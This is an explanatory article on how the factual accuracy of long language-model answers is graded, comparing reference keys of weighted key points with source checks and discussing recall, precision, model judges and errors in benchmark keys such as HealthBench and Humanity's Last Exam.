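# Grading the factual accuracy of long model answers: reference keys and primary sources

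## What an accuracy score for a long answer measures

Language models often answer a question with a paragraph or a page that makes many separate factual statements. People who build, test or buy the models want a number for how accurate such a long-form answer is. A grader, who may be a person or another language model (called a judge), can produce that number in two ways. The grader can compare the answer with a reference key, written in advance, that sets out what a good answer should contain. Or the grader can do a source check, judging whether a document supports each statement, contradicts it or leaves it unsettled. Both methods produce a percentage that can be called accuracy, but they measure different things, so an answer can score well on one and badly on the other.

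### Why "right" and "wrong" are not enough

Short answers are easier to grade. In *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (2003), Ellen Voorhees of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) observed that a grader can mark the reply to a simple factual question right or wrong, but that even slightly more complex questions call for partial credit. She was working out how to grade replies to questions that ask for a definition, such as "What is mold?"

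Grading long answers from language models requires a lot of partial credit, because an all-or-nothing rule would give zero both to a text with two thirds of its facts correct and to one with a tenth correct. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) asked three commercial systems for short biographies and split the results into single facts. A biography of roughly 110 to 155 words contained, on average, between 26 and 41 facts. Even single sentences often needed partial credit, since about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with facts that it did not.

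The natural unit is therefore the claim, one factual statement that a grader can check by itself. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) defines a checkable claim as a description of a single event or state, with the details, such as time and place, that identify it. An example is "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California". The definition excludes advice, opinions and figurative comparisons such as "Betacyanin is like a superhero cape", from a model's answer about a plant pigment. A grader who treats every sentence as a factual claim will penalize a model for including them. The amount of checkable material also varies with the task. *VERISCORE* reports 2.31 checkable claims per sentence when GPT-4 continued passages from nonfiction books, and 0.03 when it wrote stories.

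An answer can also be accurate but leave out important facts. Min and colleagues give the example of a generated biography of Mary I of England that accurately covers her parents, her exclusion from the succession and the humiliation of being declared illegitimate, but never explains how she got back into the line of succession and became queen.

Even a simple error rate depends on whether it counts claims or answers. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a 2025 chart based on real use of ChatGPT, reports both. The model o3 had a slightly lower share of incorrect claims than GPT-4o (12.7% versus 12.9%), but a slightly higher share of answers with at least one major incorrect claim (22.0% versus 20.6%).

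### One question, two methods

Voorhees's trial included the question "Who is Christopher Reeve?" A NIST assessor listed six facts. Three were vital, meaning that a good definition had to contain them: Reeve was an actor, had an accident, and underwent treatment. The other three were welcome but optional, and included his autobiography and his activism on spinal cord injury. Voorhees called these facts nuggets, and other researchers call them criteria. A general term is "key point", meaning an item in a reference key that the grader marks as met or not met. One system returned a few fragments that described Reeve as an actor, mentioned the riding accident and the paralysis, called him a spokesman for the cause, and added that he "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'".

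A grader with the key looks for each item in turn. The answer includes the acting and the accident but omits the treatment. Its claim about the television film earns no credit because no key point covers it, and the grader can finish grading without checking whether the claim is correct.

A grader who checks sources starts with the answer rather than the reference key. The grader treats the mention of the film like any other claim and looks for a document that supports it, perhaps a broadcast schedule. The missing treatment doesn't affect the result, because a source check covers only what the answer contains.

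Each method has its own fraction:

- **Recall** = key points that the answer meets ÷ all key points in the key.
- **Precision** = claims in the answer that the documents support ÷ all claims in the answer that the grader checked.

Voorhees computed recall over the vital facts only, so the Reeve answer scored 2/3. If a grader split the same answer into six claims and found documents supporting five, the answer's precision would be 5/6. Neither number is safe to use alone. Voorhees pointed out that a system that returned its entire document collection would reach perfect recall on every question. A system that wrote only one cautious sentence could reach perfect precision.

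She wanted to measure both precision and recall but could measure only recall. Her assessors found it unworkable to list every fact in a response (it is unclear, for example, how many the fragment about "Rear Window" contains), so the denominator of precision was unknown. She used length instead. Each listed fact that a response contained earned it an allowance of 100 characters, and text beyond the allowance lowered the score. The method was crude, but two assessors working separately ranked the eight competing systems in the same order, except for one pair with nearly equal scores. That same year NIST added definition questions to its Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of public evaluations, and scored them separately from factoid and list questions.

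For *FActScore*, Min and colleagues had a language model draft a list of the facts in each model-written biography. Human annotators corrected the list, and a second group checked every item against Wikipedia, at a cost of about $4 per biography. ChatGPT's precision, the share of its listed facts that Wikipedia supported, was 58.3%. PerplexityAI, which could search the web, reached only 71.5%. The paper left recall for future work.

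Fact lists came back into use, this time with language models. In *The Great Nugget Recall*, Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) used models both to write the key points and to look for them in answers, and they stress that their scores measure only recall. The TREC 2025 organizers used both methods on the submitted answers, matching them against key points and comparing each sentence with the document it cited, according to *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026). In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Dietz (2026) sorts key points into things an answer must have, should have and should avoid. Listing things to avoid lets a grader catch errors, but only those the key's writer foresaw.

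### Reading the label on a score

The vocabulary is not uniform, and a familiar word on a results table may stand for an unfamiliar fraction. "Recall" is the worst offender. Song and colleagues compute it without any key. They count the supported claims in an answer, S, and divide by a target number K, with a ceiling of 1:

recall = min(S/K, 1)

K is the median number of claims that the tested models produced for that type of question. If K is 20 and an answer makes 25 claims, 15 of them supported, precision is 15/25, or 0.60, and recall is 15/20, or 0.75. The usual way to combine them is the harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which here is about 0.67. *FactCorrector* (2026) still defines precision and recall this way. The measure penalizes very short answers, but an answer made up of twenty supported trivial claims gets a full score, because the measure doesn't account for whether a reader needed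 those facts.

At TREC 2025, "weighted recall" has yet another meaning, the share of an answer's sentences backed by the documents they cite, with half credit for partial backing. Upadhyay and colleagues also use "support" both for a document that backs a sentence and for an answer that contains a key point.

The word "accuracy" can mislead more seriously when the score also counts missing content. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, collected the AI Overviews that Google displays above its search results for 3,611 health questions. They graded the overviews with rubrics that physicians had written for HealthBench, an OpenAI test set. A rubric is a key whose points carry weights, some of them negative. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy. Missing content accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points and errors in the overviews for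 11%, so the score mostly measured recall and does not show that nearly half of what the overviews told people was false.

### Four properties that a claim can have

These labels cover four properties that people easily confuse. The table shows what each property depends on and a case where it differs from another. Min and colleagues found the film awards and newspaper cases in their own checks, and the other two are invented.

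| Property | What decides it | A case where it comes apart |
|---|---|---|
| The claim matches the key | The reference key | A key from before an election lists the old mayor. An answer that names her still earns the point after she has left office. |
| The cited page supports the claim | The page that the answer cites | A sentence on Wikipedia credits a film with bringing its director several debut awards. He won one. |
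| The best available evidence supports the claim | The most reliable documents anyone can find | A birth register is the best evidence for a date of birth, and the clerk wrote down the wrong day. |
| The claim is true | How things are | Zamfir Arbore worked for the newspaper *Românul*. The newspaper's Wikipedia page records this, but a grader who opens only his own page finds no support. |

A source check measures whether the document that the grader consulted supports a claim. The standard test comes from Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. The grader puts "According to this document" in front of the claim and asks whether an ordinary reader would agree. Suppose the claim is that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out, and the document gives his birth date as February 25, 1943 and the release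 as November 1968. The claim passes because the reader can work out his age from the dates, even though the document doesn't state it. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately don't judge whether the claim is true, and they leave the quality of the document to a separate assessment. Min and colleagues likewise define every score relative to a chosen body of documents, which they assume does not contradict itself.

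A grader can only check whether documents support a claim, not directly whether the claim is true. Choosing better documents makes a supported claim more likely to be true but doesn't guarantee it.

Agnoli and colleagues compared two of these properties in practice. Besides grading the overviews with the rubrics, they used a classifier to judge whether the cited pages supported each cited statement. After correcting for the classifier's errors, they estimated that 56.7% of those statements had support. One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, advice that appeared on none of the pages it cited. Across all the overviews, the share of supported statements had almost no correlation with the rubric score for accuracy and completeness (a rank correlation of 0.01, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Overviews that cited nothing scored about as well as the rest.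 Some of this may be noise, since the classifier agreed with human coders on only 81% of a sample, and shorter questions did show a faint correlation of 0.06. Still, a rubric score that mostly reflects omissions is a poor guide to whether the cited pages support the statements an overview makes.

### Primary sources and retellings

When a cited page falls short of the best evidence, it is usually because the page retells what another source says. A primary source is the document that first establishes or records a fact, such as the report of an experiment, the text of a statute, a court's judgment or a dataset. Anyone who summarizes it can omit a condition or misread a result, and a grader who sees only the summary can't detect the error.

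The best-known case in medicine began in 1980, when the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a five-sentence letter. It reported a low rate of addiction among 39,946 hospital inpatients, about a third of whom had received narcotics. According to Becker's 2017 editorial in the *BMJ*, other authors cited the letter 608 times, mostly as evidence that addiction is rare in patients prescribed opioids. CBS News reported that most of them did not mention that the letter concerned only hospital patients, while doctors came to prescribe the drugs for bad backs and arthritis.

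Suppose a model's answer claims that addiction is rare among people who take opioids for chronic back pain. The letter has no data on such patients, so a grader who opens it cannot mark the claim as supported, but a grader who opens one of the citing papers instead may well do so. Counting the papers that agree does not help, since their citations lead back to the same five sentences.

Less famous errors of this kind are common. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) call them quotation errors, meaning references that do not support the author's claim. In *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, Jergas and Baethge (2015) analyzed 28 studies and put the rate at 25.4%, with major errors at 11.9%. That may be too high. Most earlier work had divided the number of errors by the number of references, but in *Accuracy of cited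 "facts" in medical research articles*, Mogull (2017) divided by the number of quotations examined and got a lower figure. But the lowest estimate in the 2015 analysis was 6.7%, even though specialists write these papers and other specialists review them.

An encyclopedia article restates other sources by design, and it can do so wrongly. One Wikipedia sentence about a director's several awards cites a news article that does not support it. A search snippet provides even less evidence, because it shows only a few lines of a page and often omits qualifications, such as that a finding applies only to inpatients. When human annotators for Song and colleagues compared 320 claims with lists of search results, they found that the results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted only 2.8%. They could not settle the remaining 42% or so, in some cases because the claim was too vague for any document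 to decide and in others because the results did not mention part of it. A low score against snippets can therefore reflect incomplete evidence as much as false claims.

Checking a primary source shows what it contains but doesn't always answer the reader's question. The 1980 letter was itself a primary source, but a careful review of many studies would be better evidence about the risk of addiction in long-term use than any single study.

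## Writing a reference key and grading against it

To grade against a reference key, someone first writes or collects what a good answer should contain, splits it into key points and gives each point a weight. A grader then marks each point as met or not met, and a program adds up the marks. Each question needs only one key, which graders reuse for every answer, so people who compare many models can spend most of their effort on the key.

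### Writing the expected content

The simplest key is a reference answer in prose. Examination boards publish many of these, so there is often no need to write one. But a prose answer shows only one route to a good result, and the grader still has to work out which parts of it matter. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, describes a German benchmark in which a model judge graded against a reference solution. The judge disagreed with human graders most about presentation and about results reached by a different line of reasoning.

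A list of key points states each requirement separately, so a reader can dispute one verdict without regrading the whole answer. Such a list may also bring a model's marks closer to a human's. Nagl cites a study of German law exams in which GPT-5 agreed with the human graders more when it had the grading scheme than when it had the sample solution, and most when it had both. The same material lowered GPT-5.1's agreement with the graders, so it is worth testing a key on the model that will use it.

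Experts write better keys than models do, according to the comparisons in Nagl's review, but their time is expensive. In *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), one expert drafted each question and its criteria, a second reviewed them, and a third made the final adjustments. The test set has 101 questions and 2,593 criteria and took more than 2,800 hours of human work.

Using a model can reduce the time experts spend writing a key. *LiveMedBench* (2026) uses one to turn physicians' written answers into weighted criteria. Pradeep and colleagues report that at TREC 2024, NIST assessors needed about 2.5 hours to write the key points for one question from scratch, and about one hour to edit a model's draft. They suspect that the draft influenced what the assessors put in the final list. Experts and models both make mistakes, so any key needs checking before use.

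### Splitting it into key points and weighting them

Each point in a reference key has to make sense by itself, because the grader may see no other part of the key. The design rules for *PanCanBench* (2026), a test on pancreatic cancer, call for complete sentences, and the people who write the key get several model-written answers to test their wording on.

A key point should also contain only one requirement. Under the grading instructions for HealthBench, which *JHealthBench-L* (2026) reproduces, an answer meets a criterion with several parts only if it meets every part. If a criterion requires the year and the place of a treaty, an answer that gives only the year gets the same zero as one that gives neither. Splitting the criterion in two solves this, although Nagl notes that making items ever smaller does not always improve grading.

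Some criteria are impossible to mark reliably. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, audited 300 criteria from existing test sets and removed about 6% as ambiguous or unverifiable. The main problem was criteria without a fixed standard, such as one that requires the "most up-to-date" information without naming a date or source.

The weights can be as simple as two classes, vital and optional, which NIST has used since 2003 (TREC now calls the optional points "okay"). Sharma and colleagues use whole numbers from −5 to 5 and treat a weight of 4 or 5, positive or negative, as mandatory. HealthBench uses weights from −10 to 10. A wider scale lets a physician give more weight to a missed emergency than to a missed detail, but weighting is subjective, and people and models do it differently. At TREC 2024, GPT-4o labeled 73% of its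 own key points vital, while the assessors labeled about 60% of theirs vital.

### Marking each point

The table shows five key points that GPT-4o wrote for a TREC 2024 question about how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade, and GPT-4o's verdicts on one system's answer.

| Key point | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers captured people and sold them to Europeans | vital | fully stated |
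| They waged wars to capture more people | vital | not stated |
| They exchanged slaves for firearms | vital | partly stated |
| The trade could not have reached its scale without them | vital | fully stated |
| The trade increased slavery within Africa | okay | partly stated |

Graders differ in how often they use the "partly stated" verdict, though it looks fairer than a plain yes or no. When GPT-4o and NIST's assessors marked the same answers against the same edited key points, GPT-4o chose it 18.7% of the time and the assessors 6.6%. Sharma and colleagues tested yes-or-no marking against a scheme with partial credit, and Nagl cites their work among the evidence that graders agree more on yes-or-no verdicts. Part of that extra agreement comes from recording less information, since two graders who would have given 40% and 60% credit may both write "no".

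A model can mark one key point per request or many at once. HealthBench uses one request per criterion. With this approach, Agnoli and colleagues needed 41,180 requests to grade 3,474 of Google's overviews, which had a median of 12 criteria each. Putting the whole key in one request is cheaper, but the verdicts may then influence each other. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) grades criteria separately because of the halo effect, long known from human raters, in which an impression of one quality affects the ratings of others.

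Several experiments have found that judging many items in one request makes the judgments less reliable. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), marking all criteria together lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. A small judge, Qwen2.5-3B, also became more lenient, mostly toward criteria in the early and middle parts of the list. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had small open models judge 2,000 separate items, 25 at a time. Reshuffling the batches changed 11% to 22% of the decisions on two of the tasks, flagging harmful comments and grading short answers. Those items were unrelated texts, so the figure may not apply to key points for a single answer. Xie and Alanwar recommend separate requests for ambiguous items and point out that caching the shared part of the prompt saves most of the extra cost. For a reference key, the shared part would be the question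 and the answer.

### Adding up the marks

Most scores in use are a form of recall or a weighted score. Plain recall counts all key points, while vital recall counts only the vital ones, as in Voorhees's trial. Vital recall was the main score at TREC 2024, where only a fully stated point counted as met. On the five points in the table, plain recall is 2/5, or 0.40, and vital recall is 2/4, or 0.50. Half credit for the partly stated points would raise plain recall to 0.60.

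HealthBench uses a weighted score:

- **Weighted score** = points of all criteria met, positive and negative ÷ sum of the positive points.

HealthBench's grading instructions give "is overly verbose" and "fails to give the user accurate information" as examples of criteria that can carry negative points. A grader marks such a criterion as "met" when the answer has the fault. Suppose that verbosity deducts 3 points and inaccuracy 8, and that the positive criteria are worth 20 points in total (all three numbers are invented). An answer that earns 14 of the 20 points but is too long scores (14 − 3)/20, or 0.55. If it also misinforms the user, it scores (14 − 3 − 8)/20, or 0.15. The denominator includes only the positive points, so an answer with all the expected content and none of the listed faults scores 1.

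Penalties can push an answer's score below zero, and evaluators handle this differently. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), which follows the official HealthBench protocol, averages the scores and then limits the average to the range from 0 to 1. The pseudocode in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) limits each answer's score before averaging. For two answers with scores of −0.50 and 0.80, averaging first gives 0.15, while limiting each score first gives 0.40. Limiting first counts every negative score as zero, so the average doesn't reflect how bad the worst answers are.

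The arithmetic belongs in a program in any case, because, as Nagl notes, models make mistakes when they add.

### AutoNuggetizer: a model at every step

Pradeep and colleagues automated the whole procedure for TREC 2024 in a system called AutoNuggetizer. The questions came from the logs of the Bing search engine, and answers could run to 400 words. The system works as follows:

1. A model picks out the passages that relate to the question from those that the competing systems retrieved.
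2. GPT-4o reads the passages in turn and keeps updating a list of at most 30 facts, each 1 to 12 words long.
3. GPT-4o labels each fact "vital" or "okay", and the program keeps the 20 most important.
4. GPT-4o receives an answer with up to ten key points at a time and marks each one as fully, partly or not stated.
5. The program calculates the recall for each question and averages it over all questions.

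To test this, NIST's assessors graded 45 sets of answers to 56 questions by hand. Each set came from one configuration of a competing system. The assessors edited a model's draft of the key for 36 questions and wrote the key themselves for the other 20.

Pradeep and colleagues then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For whole systems, scored by vital recall, tau was 0.887 against the edited keys. Ignoring ties, this means the automatic and human scores put about 94% of system pairs in the same order. Tau was lower, at 0.727, against the keys written from scratch, partly because there were fewer questions to average over.

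Agreement was much weaker on single questions. The average tau per question was 0.490 with the edited keys, which means that about three in four pairs were in the same order. An edited key had about nine vital points, so one disputed verdict changes an answer's score by roughly 11 percentage points. Such errors tend to cancel out over many questions, but they can decide the ranking on one. When GPT-4o did only the marking and used the assessors' edited keys, tau per question rose to 0.662. Much of the disagreement therefore came from the automatic keys, which suggests that human time is better spent editing keys than marking answers. Pradeep and colleagues consider the fully automatic version good enough to compare systems but not to diagnose faults in individual answers.

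Another test, *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025), applied AutoNuggetizer to about 5,100 comparisons in which users had seen two answers and picked the better one. Where the user had a clear favorite, that answer scored higher only 53% to 55% of the time. Otherwise it scored lower or the scores were too close to call. This is weak evidence against the method, since a user's preference isn't a measure of completeness. For the one-word query "Potatoes", the user preferred an answer about varieties and cooking, but one about history and nutrition scored higher on the key points.

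### How capable the grader has to be

If grading depends mostly on the key, a cheap model might grade as well as an expensive one. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested this on 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. A frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, extracted the keys from the published exam papers. Two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each answered the questions at three levels of reasoning effort, producing six sets of answers. Lin added a set of official answers and a blank set. Each of the six combinations of model and effort level then graded all eight sets three times, for 3,456 grades in total.

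Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, and differences between graders explained 0.2%. Luna's answers scored up to 0.143 of full marks higher when it used more reasoning effort to write them, but more effort in grading changed any grader's scores by at most 0.006. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both much more expensive, graded the same answers and gave nearly the same scores.

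Lin then removed parts of the key on 12 of the questions and measured reliability, here the share of the variation in scores that comes from the answers and not from the graders. Reliability was 0.880 with the full key and 0.888 without the criteria and levels. When Lin also removed the official answer, reliability fell to 0.628 and the average score rose by 0.074 of full marks. The official answer therefore accounted for nearly all of the key's effect on reliability. Graders could still tell good answers from bad ones on a mathematics question, because they could solve it themselves. On questions where they needed the official answer, the differences between scores shrank to about a third of their former size.

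This is good evidence that cheap graders apply a key consistently, but not that the key is right. The official answers scored 0.990 on average, but the graders were shown those same answers and would probably have rewarded a wrong official answer just as consistently. No human marked the answers. The evidence is weakest for long answers. Sonnet's answers averaged only about 520 characters, and on the essays all six writers scored within 0.04 of each other, whatever key the graders had. Lin could not tell whether the essays were equally good or the graders had failed to distinguish them.

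*PRBench* (2025) had two experts and several models mark the same criteria on 101 professional tasks, and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. The two experts reached 0.589 with each other. The inexpensive o4-mini reached 0.603 with the experts, practically the same as GPT-4.1 at 0.605, but Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 0.535. A key does not help when the grading model is too weak. On the criteria for long research reports that Peng and colleagues collected, the small Llama-3.1-8B was right 51.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50% (both figures give equal weight to met and unmet criteria).

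### Finding a key point in a long text

A key point is harder to mark when the answer is long and words the point differently. *LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) illustrates this with a question about influential European film directors. The key lists Federico Fellini, but the answer calls him "Il Maestro", so a program that matches words misses him. The key also lists Ingmar Bergman, but the answer mentions only a "Bergman Jr.", which the program may wrongly accept as a match.

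LongRecall splits the reference key and the answer into facts. For each fact in the key, it finds a few facts in the answer with similar wording and uses a model to check whether any of them states the same thing. If none does, it searches again by meaning and repeats the check. The final score is recall, the share of facts in the key that the answer states.

The table compares the methods on two sets of questions. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, calculated here over the matches each method found. Another model, Llama-3.3-70B, classified the matches as correct or incorrect. Its labels had earlier agreed closely with the researchers' on a sample.

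| Method | F1, answers that are lists | F1, paragraphs on expert topics |
|---|---|---|
| Matching words | 0.78 | 0.01 |
| One prompt with both texts (Gemini 1.5 Flash) | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| LongRecall (Gemini 1.5 Flash) | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| LongRecall (Qwen2.5-32B) | 0.91 | 0.55 |

Word matching is almost useless on free paragraphs. On lists, the model given the single long prompt often matched a fact in the key to itself instead of to the answer. These models are old, so the gap between the methods is more informative than the scores. Where people and models disagreed, the models were usually stricter, as GPT-4o was at TREC. In one case, an answer correctly described the location of the town of Pittston but left out Luzerne County, which the key included. The people accepted the match, but the models did not.

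Graders do worse when they have to compare two whole answers with a prose reference. *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) collected 7,323 pairs of answers of similar quality and asked which one was better according to the reference, or whether they tied. People with doctorates agreed with the established verdicts 79.9% of the time, compared with 62.5% for GPT-5 and 52.6% for ROUGE, a measure of word overlap. The models almost never called a tie; GPT-4o recognized 9.2% of the ties in English. Frequent errors in the models examined included missing the key points and not penalizing irrelevant or incorrect details.

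Models have done much better when marking single criteria. In the test by Peng and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview marked the criteria for research reports averaging about 7,100 tokens with 94.7% accuracy, against 94.5% for the human annotators. The two results are not directly comparable, because Gemini is a newer model than GPT-5, the pairs in LFQA-E were deliberately close, and Peng and colleagues had already removed the vague criteria. But they still support splitting a key into clear points rather than asking a model for an overall impression.

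### Cost, repeatability and omissions

Grading with an existing key takes little work because the grader needs no documents. At TREC 2024, human assessors could cover only 45 of the 146 submitted sets of answers, while AutoNuggetizer scored all of them on all 301 questions. In tests by Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, writing a key and marking two answers against it took two to three seconds.

The results are also repeatable. When Lin's graders marked the same answer again, they gave exactly the same score 73% of the time. Because the key stays fixed, a team can grade this month's model and next month's against the same standard, as long as it also keeps the same grader and instructions.

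The method's most distinctive strength is that it can detect what an answer leaves out. The answer about the triangular trade did not mention that African rulers waged wars to capture more people. The key listed the wars as a vital point, so the omission lowered the answer's vital recall on the five points shown by a quarter.

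## Checking the key before using it

A reference key can reveal omissions only if it is sound. The grader assumes the key is correct, so an error in it directly affects the scores. The table shows five common faults in an invented key for the question "How do I vote in the next election?"

| Fault | Example | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | The key says polls close at 8 p.m., but they close at 9 | Correct answers lose the point, and answers with the same mistake gain it |
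| Incomplete | The key does not mention bringing identification | Answers that leave this out score too high |
| Out of date | The key gives last year's registration deadline | Current answers lose the point, and outdated ones gain it |
| Tied to one region | The key expects voters to register themselves | Correct answers for a country with automatic registration lose the point |
| Badly worded | The key demands the words "photo identification" | An answer that says "passport or driving license" may lose the point |

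For key points with negative weights, a fault can also cost a good answer points that it had already earned.

### One error, many wrong grades

A wrong point in the reference key can distort the verdict on every answer to that question, from every model, for as long as people reuse the key, while a grader's mistake affects only one verdict. Grading more answers doesn't average out an error in the key.

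Suppose that 10% of the keys in a test of short questions are wrong, and that no model gives the same wrong answers. A model that answers 95% of the questions correctly then scores about 85.5%, and one that answers 85% correctly scores about 76.5%. The models are still ranked correctly, but both scores are too low, and the better model loses more points. A model that shares the key's mistakes, perhaps because it learned from the same outdated pages, could score higher than a better one.

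Errors spread further when software generates the keys. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examined tax questions whose reference answers came from a program. The program left out a rule that one line of the calculation can't fall below zero. Restoring the rule changed 27 of the 300 reference answers.

*ClinicalBench* (2026), a test on hospital records, had worse problems. An emergency physician reviewed 241 records, each with a reference answer and a model's answer, and rated 44% of the reference answers fully correct and 29.5% outright wrong. The software that produced the key had mixed up drugs ordered during a hospital stay with drugs prescribed at discharge, and had treated "history of" a disease as meaning that the disease was over. Faulty reference answers accounted for 63% of the cases in which the automatic grader wrongly failed a model's answer. This was one physician's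 judgment in an internal audit, but it suggests that a better grader would have fixed only a minority of those failures.

### Humanity's Last Exam

A key written by experts can also be wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions by nearly 1,000 contributors. The organizers first tried each question on leading models and rejected it if the models got it right. Reviewers with graduate degrees then assessed the remaining questions in two rounds.

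In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, used AI analysis and human reviewers to check the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It found that 29 ± 3.7% of the answers conflicted with published literature. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. In response, FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

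The way the organizers selected questions probably made the problem worse. If the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, so the question passes the difficulty test. For example, if contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and models solve 80% of the rest, the test lets through 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones. The share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%. These numbers are invented, but the real test was about as strict, letting through roughly 13,000 questions from more than 70,000 logged attempts.

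The benchmark's makers did their own recheck and reported an error rate of 18%. FutureHouse's margin of error is too small to explain the gap between that and its own figure of 29%. More likely, the two checks used different standards. FutureHouse compared the answers with published literature, whereas Phan and colleagues discuss the issue as a rate of disagreement among experts. An expert may defend an answer that a paper contradicts, for example because the paper is weak or the question has a narrower meaning. Neither figure is exactly the share of false answers, and FutureHouse's doesn't extend to the benchmark's other subjects, such as mathematics.

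When a question has a short answer, an error in the key invalidates the grade for the whole question. With a long answer, one wrong point in the key affects only part of the score, but there are more points that could be wrong. If 3% of key points are wrong, independently of each other, about 31% of keys with 12 points contain at least one error.

### Using models to find suspect keys

Checking every key by hand is slow, and disagreement among models can show where to look first. *From Small to Large* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to audit the keys of 612 medical exam questions. The sample included 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed, 107 that all twelve tested models missed, and 60 that all twelve solved. The auditor chose its own answer before judging the key, without seeing the other models' answers. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, then re-examined every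 objection.

Of the 136 objections, 125 held up. This share doesn't represent the error rate of the whole test, because most of the sampled questions were suspicious ones. Removing the 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and barely changed the ranking.

Agreement among models on an answer other than the key's was a useful warning sign. On 94 of the questions that every model missed, at least eight models chose the same answer, and the objection to the key held up on 59 of them. But the audit relied on models throughout, and models can share a misconception, so a person should still check a suspect key against a source before changing it.

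### Tracing HealthBench Professional to guidelines

Each point in a key for long answers needs checking. HealthBench Professional contains 525 conversations started by medical professionals and 1,135 criteria written by physicians. In *Position*, Kaul and Khurshid (2026) set aside 150 criteria about matters such as formatting, used Gemini 3 Flash to compare the other 985 with clinical guidelines and similar authoritative documents, and inspected the results by hand.

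| Result | Criteria | Share of the 985 |
|---|---|---|
| A passage supports the criterion | 881 | 89.4% |
| The document has nothing on it | 67 | 6.8% |
| The document contradicts it | 28 | 2.8% |
| The document says that evidence or consensus is lacking | 9 | 0.9% |

Kaul and Khurshid allow for labeling errors and claim only that about 86% of the criteria have support. The 67 criteria without a passage are not necessarily wrong, because a physician may have relied on clinical experience or another document. The 28 contradicted criteria are the most urgent to recheck, although in some cases the guideline may be outdated and the physician correct.

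Kaul and Khurshid present a high share of supported criteria as a problem. Clinicians follow guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time, according to estimates from large studies. Some departures reflect outdated training, but others may reflect sound judgment about individual patients. Physicians who write criteria may rely on the guidelines instead of using all of their experience. A criterion that repeats an outdated guideline would count as supported in this audit, even though a better answer would lose points for not meeting it.

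### Wording that changes the score

A medically correct criterion can still grade answers poorly. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, used GPT-5.4 to check the same benchmark for eight kinds of fault. The model flagged 29.6% of the criteria as bundling several requirements and 65.4% as misaligned or rigid. The second label covers criteria that grade the wrong thing, build in a false assumption or demand something the question did not ask for.

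Both figures depend heavily on which model flags the faults. When Dixit and Hosseini counted only the faults that a majority of five models flagged, the shares fell to 11.3% and 55.9%. The models also agreed poorly on which criteria were faulty, with average kappas of 0.08 to 0.30 depending on the fault. No clinician labeled the faults, so the shares are a reason to reread the criteria rather than a measured error rate. The same majority found that 89.1% of conversations lacked a criterion for something the prompt implied, which suggests incomplete keys are common too.

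Dixit and Hosseini tested how only one fault, bundling, affected scores. They split each bundled criterion into parts, shared its points equally among them, and had the same grader mark the same answers again. For example, if a 6-point criterion requires "at least one of" three things, an answer with one of them earns 6 points before the split and 2 after it. If the criterion requires "all of" the three, an answer with two earns nothing before the split and 4 points after it.

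The scores moved as expected. Splitting "at least one of" criteria lowered scores on the conversations that contained them, by 8.4 points when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite graded its own answers and by 15.9 when GPT-5.4 graded them. Splitting "all of" criteria raised scores by 18.9 points on the conversations it affected. When a common grader scored six models' answers, splitting every bundle lowered their overall scores by 0.6 to 2.9 points and didn't change their order. Splitting can raise scores instead if many bundles carry penalties. It did so for most models on MentalHealthBench, where 53% of the "at least one of" bundles carry them.

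Splitting isn't always an improvement. If any one of three drugs would be a suitable treatment, the physician means "at least one of" literally, and an answer shouldn't have to name all three.

### Keys that assume one country

A key can also be right in one country and wrong in another. To measure this, *JHealthBench-L* adapted 79 HealthBench consultations to Japan and graded 18 models with both the adapted criteria and a plain machine translation. For example, it replaced foreign ambulance numbers with Japan's 119 and American blood-pressure categories with Japanese ones. Changing names was not always enough. In a case about cough syrup, the Japanese product had different ingredients, so a criterion with only the name changed would have penalized an accurate statement about them.

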